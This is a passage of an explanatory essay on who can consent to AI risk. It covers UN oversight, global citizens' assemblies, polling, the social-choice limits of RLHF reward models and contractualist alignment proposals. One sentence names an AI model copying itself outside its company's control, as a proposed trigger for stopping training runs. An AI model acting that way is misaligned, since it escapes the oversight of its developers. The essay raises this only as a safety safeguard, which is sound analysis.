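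An elected government also has little reason to protect foreigners. If launching an advanced AI would make Americans much richer while exposing everyone to the same small risk, American voters might support it and Nigerians might not. Nigerians would have no vote in American elections, and their government would have no power over the company unless it operated in Nigeria.

On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could give Nigerians some influence, but not necessarily a fair share. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Assembly's resolutions generally don't bind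 states, and the United States and China can each veto binding decisions of the Security Council. Many governments at the UN also never won a free election, so their votes are weak evidence of what their people want.

### Citizens chosen by lot

The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore would give a central role to people who are neither politicians nor executives. With Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The case for it goes as follows:

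1. AI companies say they want to slow down, but each fears that its rivals will not. The United States and China have the same fear about each other.
2. The two races are connected, because American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win.
3. In both races, everyone would do better by slowing down together than by racing, so long as they trusted the others to keep to the agreement.
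4. Trust requires a way to check what companies are doing, and a witness whom all sides believe.
5. Independent evaluators can do the checking. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds, so rivals have little reason to rely on their verdicts.
6. A citizens' assembly that belongs to no company or country could be a more credible witness.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. The stag is worth more to everyone, but a hunter who expects somebody else to leave should take the hare.

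Whether a company should slow down can depend on how much it trusts its rivals, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that slowing down is worth 10 to a company if all its rivals do the same, and 0 if any of them races. Racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. The company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that everyone else will. With four rivals who are each 90 per cent likely to keep the agreement, independently of one another, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so it should slow down. If each is only 85 per cent likely to keep it, the chance is about 52 per cent and the company should race. Slightly better inspections could therefore prevent an agreement from collapsing.

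But this works only if the companies and governments are in a stag hunt. Suppose racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 12, more than slowing down together. A company would then race even if it were certain its rivals would keep the agreement. A witness could not change its mind, so it would need to face a penalty. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is true for someone who thinks the danger is high, but an executive who thinks it is very low and expects to make trillions of dollars may disagree.

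Organisers have already tried a global assembly on another subject, holding the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis in 2021. They used a lottery to pick 100 places on a map, giving more populated areas a higher chance of selection. Local organisations found several possible members near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 who roughly matched the world's population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members heard from experts, discussed the evidence online with the help of interpreters, and wrote a declaration for that year's UN climate conference.

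The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign with a similar aim but a more gradual approach. It calls for international AI governance to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation, and for local decisions about AI to draw on the views of everyone they affect. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and then recommended ways to include citizens in the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September, it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. Communities could start using it without waiting for a treaty, but their assemblies would only advise decision-makers and would have no power to set how fast companies build AI.

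Members of a citizens' assembly would know much less about AI than the people building it, but they could still judge how much risk to accept, because that is partly a question of values. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. Its members could reach a sensible conclusion without becoming doctors, but they needed to hear from a fair range of witnesses, which gave whoever chose the witnesses a lot of influence. With AI, experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Without access to that evidence, an assembly might rely on whichever expert spoke best.

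Assemblies are also slow. The Irish members discussed abortion over about five months, and the referendum came a year after that. Even Anthropic's six-week delay would have ended before a similar assembly had finished hearing evidence. A permanent assembly could set rules in advance, such as requiring all training runs above a certain size to stop if evaluators found that a model had copied itself outside a company's control. Evaluators could then act at once, and the assembly could review the decision later.

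Selecting members is harder than drawing names. When the British parliament set up a climate assembly in 2020, the organisers sent 30,000 invitations and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. They could match the members to the population by age, education and opinions about climate change, but people who volunteer may still differ from people who don't. Someone from a country that punishes dissent might also be afraid to disagree with her government in public.

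The size of an assembly also matters. A purely random draw of 100 people from the whole world would have about an 80 per cent chance of including nobody from the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. That would be an awkward omission, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced AI chips. A small assembly can also differ from the public by chance. If 55 per cent of people would favour a pause after hearing the evidence, a random group of 100 would have a majority in favour only about 82 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for a group of 1,000.

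The biggest weakness of a global assembly is its lack of power. In Ireland, the assembly's advice changed the law because parliament called a referendum and 66 per cent of voters agreed. A global assembly has no parliament or electorate to turn its advice into law. Even national assemblies can be overruled. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149 and the government later weakened others. Landemore's version would need less power than a legislature, because it would act as a witness and would only have to be believed. But if the American or Chinese government didn't trust the assembly, it couldn't make either of them slow down.

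The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving randomly selected assemblies the power to decide would require other citizens to defer to them blindly. The members may resemble the public at the start, but they spend months learning things the public hasn't, and may end up with opinions that other citizens don't share. Those citizens can't vote them out. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection is fair in one way, but people who aren't selected haven't thereby agreed to what the assembly decides. Lafont's objection is much weaker against assemblies that only advise, since voters or their representatives can still reject the advice.

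### The world's public

A vote of every adult in the world would avoid many of these problems with representation. It would be the closest thing to asking everyone, without giving any one person a veto. But there is no global electoral register, nobody has the authority to run the vote, and some governments would never allow a free one. The result would also be very hard to enforce against a country that had voted the other way. In practice, people who want to know what the public thinks have to use polls.

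The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and also reports a Quinnipiac University poll about human survival. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed, and the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI.

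| Poll | People asked | Question, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
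| Pew, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Do you trust each of these to regulate AI effectively? | Medians of 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China |

The American results are similar even though the questions differ, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain them. AP-NORC found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Gallup's question is especially useful because respondents had to say whether they would accept slower progress to get safer AI, which is harder than just saying they want safer AI. But the question also mentioned data security, so some people may have been thinking about their privacy and not about superintelligence.

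Views elsewhere are more varied. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A worldwide vote might therefore be closer than the American figures suggest, though people who are excited about AI products may not be willing to risk extinction for them. Pew's results suggest that many people would object to leaving the decision to the United States or China, which is roughly what happens now.

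Polls can be strong evidence that the public has not consented to something. If a company claimed that Americans had accepted the present pace of AI development, the AP-NORC result would count heavily against that claim. Random sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is about 3 percentage points either way, far too small to account for a 64 per cent majority.

Polls are much weaker evidence that people *have* consented. Suppose that next year 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing at the right speed. Most of them might be judging the products they already used, without knowing about a planned system that had a 5 per cent chance of killing them. In that case they would not have agreed to that risk, and they could not have agreed to it on behalf of the other 36 per cent.

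Some people who say AI is developing too fast may want a ban on superintelligence, while others may just want schools and employers to have more time to adapt. They all favor slowing down in some way, but their answers don't show whether they would accept a longer wait for new medicines.

Pollsters could learn more by describing a particular project, including its risks, its likely benefits and who would receive them. They could also poll people again after letting them question experts who disagree with each other. This would show whether informed people found the project's terms acceptable. But respondents who said no would still have no power to stop the project, and consent means little if nobody has to consider a refusal.

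## How AI training combines conflicting preferences

People who answer a poll about AI rarely have any effect on it, but people who rate an AI's answers do. Companies train chatbots partly on such ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters often disagree, so the training has to settle whose preferences the chatbot will follow, even if nobody at the company thinks of this as a decision about fairness. RLHF works as follows:

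1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second AI model, called the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

In the standard version, the reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

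P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is an answer's score. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a, the best fit puts it about 0.4 points ahead.

The formula suits one person who is sometimes inconsistent. But if 60 people like an answer and 40 can't stand it, the reward model gives it the same score as if one person had chosen it 60 per cent of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the reward model represents a "mythical user", whose preferences may not match those of any real person.

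### One question and a hundred students

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. The company asks its customers whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for their studies. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Its answers become slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

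Suppose 60 students are richer and 40 are poorer. Answer A leaves out the grants, B explains them in detail and C mentions them briefly. The table gives invented figures for the welfare each student gets from each answer. It also gives the result of a Borda count, a voting rule in which everyone ranks the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, their second gets 1 and their last gets none.

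| Answer | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total welfare | Borda points | Least anyone gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no grants | 6 | 0 | 360 | 120 | 0 |
| B: full details | 4 | 10 | 640 | 80 | 4 |
| C: brief mention | 5 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 5 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40 in a majority vote, and it also wins the Borda count. B has the highest total welfare. C is best for the worst-off person, because nobody gets less than 5 under it.

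Contractualists compare individual claims one at a time, which favours B. A poorer student would lose 10 units if the chatbot gave A instead of B, and 5 if it gave C. No richer student loses more than 2 units under B. The figures cover only what students get from this answer. The poorer students are probably the worst off over their whole lives, and a rule that put them first would also choose B.

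### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often. In the example, the model would give A the highest score, so a chatbot that always gave the top-scoring answer would never mention the grants.

The reward model can't correct this by itself, because the comparisons it is trained on don't record how much anyone cares. Suppose the poorer students got only 2 units from B and 1 from C. They would still rank B first and A last, so everyone would make the same choices as before. But the totals would now be 360 for A, 340 for C and 320 for B, so A would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can identify the answers with the highest average welfare from such comparisons alone, however many people make them.

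If people were asked how strongly they feel, they could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

People can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 40 poorer students pretended that C was their favourite, C would get 140 points and beat A's 120, so each of them would get 5 units instead of none. Raters who tried this would have to guess how others will vote and care enough about the result to lie. Someone paid to rate hundreds of unrelated answers seems unlikely to do that, but an organised group that wants to change what a chatbot says about politics seems more likely to.

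Whoever selects the answers for comparison can also affect the result. Suppose the company adds two slightly worse versions of B. With five answers, first place is worth 4 points and last place is worth none. B now gets 280 points and A gets 240, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. A would still beat each of the other answers by 60 to 40 in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of this research, also notes that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. It argues that every method of training on preferences is in effect a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers see it that way.

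The survey also reports that AI training differs from ordinary elections, where voters choose between a few fixed candidates. A chatbot can write an enormous number of different answers, and the answers that people compare change as the chatbot learns.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a partial remedy, in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or are applying different standards. The researchers used ratings in which people had judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13 per cent and made the model only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This method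 also weighs people against one another, because it favours answers that nobody would score very low, which is closer to protecting the worst-off than to maximising the total.

### How much welfare training can lose

Real people don't always choose the answer that is better for them, and their inconsistency contains useful information. Someone with a strong preference nearly always picks the same answer, while someone who hardly cares picks almost at random. Gölz and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that, when two answers differ by d for a person, she picks the better one with probability

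1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably people choose.

To apply this to the students, we divide their figures by 10. If β is 5, a richer student chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and a poorer student chooses B over A more than 99 per cent of the time. B wins 56 per cent of these comparisons and also beats C, so training would select it. If β is 20, a richer student chooses A over B 98 per cent of the time. A then wins 59 per cent of the comparisons with B, and training selects A. Total welfare is 360, compared with 640 under B, even though the students are better at choosing what is good for them.

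Gölz and colleagues call this kind of loss distortion. They divide the highest average welfare that a model could achieve by the average that the trained model achieves, and look for the worst case. If A wins in the student example, the ratio is 640 ÷ 360, or about 1.8. Other populations can do much worse. When each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than

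(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, so in the worst case people would get only 40 per cent of the welfare they could have had. When β is 20, it is about 10, and in the worst case they would get only 10 per cent.

Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly β when β is large, which is twice the limit. In practice, the chatbot must also stay close to the original model, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. It may have no upper limit, depending on how the company chooses pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF, has the same problem.

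These results describe the worst case and don't measure how badly training usually goes. A method with a better guarantee also doesn't help everyone. When β is 20, Nash learning would choose A for the students too, because A wins most comparisons with both B and C.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid some of these losses by giving different people different answers. A chatbot that knew which students were poorer could give them B and everyone else A. Total welfare would be 60 × 6 + 40 × 10 = 760, more than any single answer could achieve.

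Their method needs only one comparison from each user, and it works even when groups overlap, as they would if some of the poorer students were also from abroad. With enough data, it gives every group on a list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. A group loses almost nothing when nearly all its members have the same favourite answer. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best single coffee for that group would have given it 8 per cent more welfare than the method did, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did.

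Small groups are still at a disadvantage, because the method needs enough raters from each group. To get equally accurate results for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, the company would need about 100 times as many ratings as for the whole population. It also has to choose which groups to include and know who belongs to them, but a student may not want a chatbot to know her family's income.

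Personalised answers work for coffee preferences, since one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's, but they can't resolve a dispute about who should receive a donated kidney.

### A limit on how much anyone loses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a method for decisions that people have to share. It maximises total welfare but sets a minimum for each person or group:

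1. Estimate each person's preferences separately from the choices they make. For kidneys, these might include how much weight someone gives to a patient's time on the waiting list or to the years of life a transplant would add.
2. Summarise the AI's decisions as a list of numbers, which the researchers call its impact. The list shows how far the AI's choices favour each of these features.
3. Calculate each person's welfare by multiplying her weight on each feature by the AI's impact on it, and adding up the results.
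4. Choose the impact with the highest total welfare among those that give everyone at least their minimum.

The method maximises Σ wₙ(θₙ · ψ), subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n. Here ψ is the impact, θₙ is person n's preferences, wₙ is their weight in the total and bₙ is their minimum. Maximising an ordinary weighted total gives the same solution if people who would otherwise fall below their minimum are given extra weight.

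Guaranteeing every student a minimum can greatly reduce the total. If every student must get at least 4 units, the chatbot can give answer B. If the minimum is 5, it has to give C, or an equal mix of A and B. Compared with B, each richer student then gains one unit, each poorer student loses five, and the total falls from 640 to 500.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to choices people had made about kidneys, charitable food deliveries, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Among the 2,387 people who supplied the chatbot data, both RLHF and simply maximising total welfare left some worse off than if the AI had picked between answers at random. The minimums removed losses below the chosen level, but stricter minimums lowered average welfare. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose minimums were hard to meet.

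The researchers also show that RLHF can have the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. Between A and B, the chatbot would give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, so poorer students would get 4 units on average. This is better for them than always getting A, but it depends on Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumption that the chatbot's choices stay partly random. A chatbot that always gave the top-scoring answer would ignore the minority. Picking a rater at random also means that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But across the four sets of data, this method fell between 16 and 42 per cent short of the highest possible total welfare.

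The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates of what people want. For the chatbot data, the estimates predicted about 75 per cent of the choices that the researchers held back for testing. For the trolley problems, they predicted 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Someone could therefore fall below her minimum without anybody noticing. The researchers calculated these effects from existing data and did not train a new chatbot, so a real system might behave differently.

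A more basic problem is that the method protects preferences whether or not they are reasonable. Someone who wanted a chatbot to insult immigrants would count as harmed by polite answers, and their preferences might get extra weight as a result. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the minimums gains power, and they leave open who that should be.

### Principles that people could accept

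A contractualist would ask whether anyone could justify the insults to the immigrants. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, take a similar approach to AI. They object to the idea that an AI should simply do what its user intends, or be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a landlord asks an AI to choose between two applicants. Helping him may harm one of them, and these aims don't specify how to weigh everyone's interests. Gabriel and Keeling also think the aims have the wrong kind of justification, one that neglects what we owe to the people an AI affects. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process, which people could accept despite having different values.

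But people also disagree about which processes are fair. The landlord might prefer a vote among property owners, while the applicants might prefer a vote among everyone who needs a home. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also favours principles that people agree on, but concedes that they may not reach agreement. It suggests that in some cases little would be lost if each person used their own AI. This would work for the students, but not for a landlord and a tenant, who have to share one decision.

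One possible process is to have people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and were more likely to endorse their choice after thinking about it. Concern for fairness explained these results better than political views or attitudes to risk did.

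Harsanyi expected a rational person in this position to choose the highest average. In the student example that is B, with an average of 6.4, but the participants' answers suggest that many people would choose C. The studies count against assuming that people would agree to maximise the total, though they don't show that Harsanyi was wrong about what is rational.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) uses Rawls's theory to argue for special attention to the worst-off when AI helps run major institutions. Such systems already influence who gets bail, a loan or welfare payments. The case for prioritizing the worst-off is stronger here than when a chatbot chooses recipes, because these institutions shape people's whole lives and are hard to avoid.

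*Resource-rational contractualism* is meant to make agreement practical for an AI that has to act quickly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI should estimate what people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when the extra accuracy is worth it. For a familiar problem, it might follow a rule based on earlier agreements. For a new one, it could simulate a negotiation between the people involved, or bring real people together to negotiate. In an experiment, the researchers used prompts to steer a model between more careful methods and ones that need less computation.

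Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an agreement is by multiplying people's gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so it protects individuals in a way that a sum doesn't. If the students would get nothing without an agreement, A scores zero and B has the highest product.

However, the result depends on what people could get without an agreement. Suppose each richer student could get 3 units from a private tutor. They would then gain 1 from B and 2 from C, while the poorer students would still gain 10 from B and 5 from C. The product of the gains is 1⁶⁰ × 10⁴⁰ for B and about a million times larger for C, at 2⁶⁰ × 5⁴⁰. The AI should therefore choose C, and the poorer students get half as much as before because the richer ones can afford tutors. The main objection to the proposal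 is that people with good alternatives can demand more, even if they have those alternatives only because of an earlier injustice.

A simulated agreement is also only hypothetical consent, so a tenant turned down by an AI can fairly say she never agreed to the outcome.

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of resource-rational contractualism based on impartial deliberation. If the students considered what was fair from everyone's point of view, they might decide that having a private tutor shouldn't entitle anyone to a better answer. But it is hard to know what impartial people would conclude, since even Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed. An AI that simulated the discussion might just repeat the opinions of its developers, or those most common in its training data.

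### What companies have asked the public

OpenAI has asked members of the public about its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) then describes a more developed process, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It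 gave no figures for how these changes affected ChatGPT's answers.

An average of 80 per cent could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. The difference matters to anyone worried about minorities. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research, so the exercise mostly avoided the problem of combining conflicting preferences.

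OpenAI admits several other limits. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The company chose the prompts, which influenced the feedback, and it didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. Participants also judged each prompt in isolation, without necessarily considering wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in ways to collect public feedback.

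Anthropic had already tried giving the public more direct influence over a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI and voted on one another's suggestions. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, which makes it easier to find statements that every group supports. The researchers turned the results into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. This model showed less social bias than one that followed Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well at language and mathematics. The experiment is better evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, although the participants could not make Anthropic use the result in its products.

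Some researchers think these exercises focus on the wrong stage. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that conflicts between the people an AI affects need continuing governance, including ways for those people to contest decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly recommends paying less attention to who takes part in training and more to making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. It compares AI systems with unelected officials, whose decisions people usually accept because elected bodies oversee the officials, who must also give reasons that others can challenge.

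Under this approach, if an AI rejected a woman's loan application, she could find out why and appeal, even if nobody had asked about her preferences during training. That would probably help her more than a survey of 1,000 strangers. Being able to appeal would help a student less if her chatbot never mentioned Pell Grants, because she wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.
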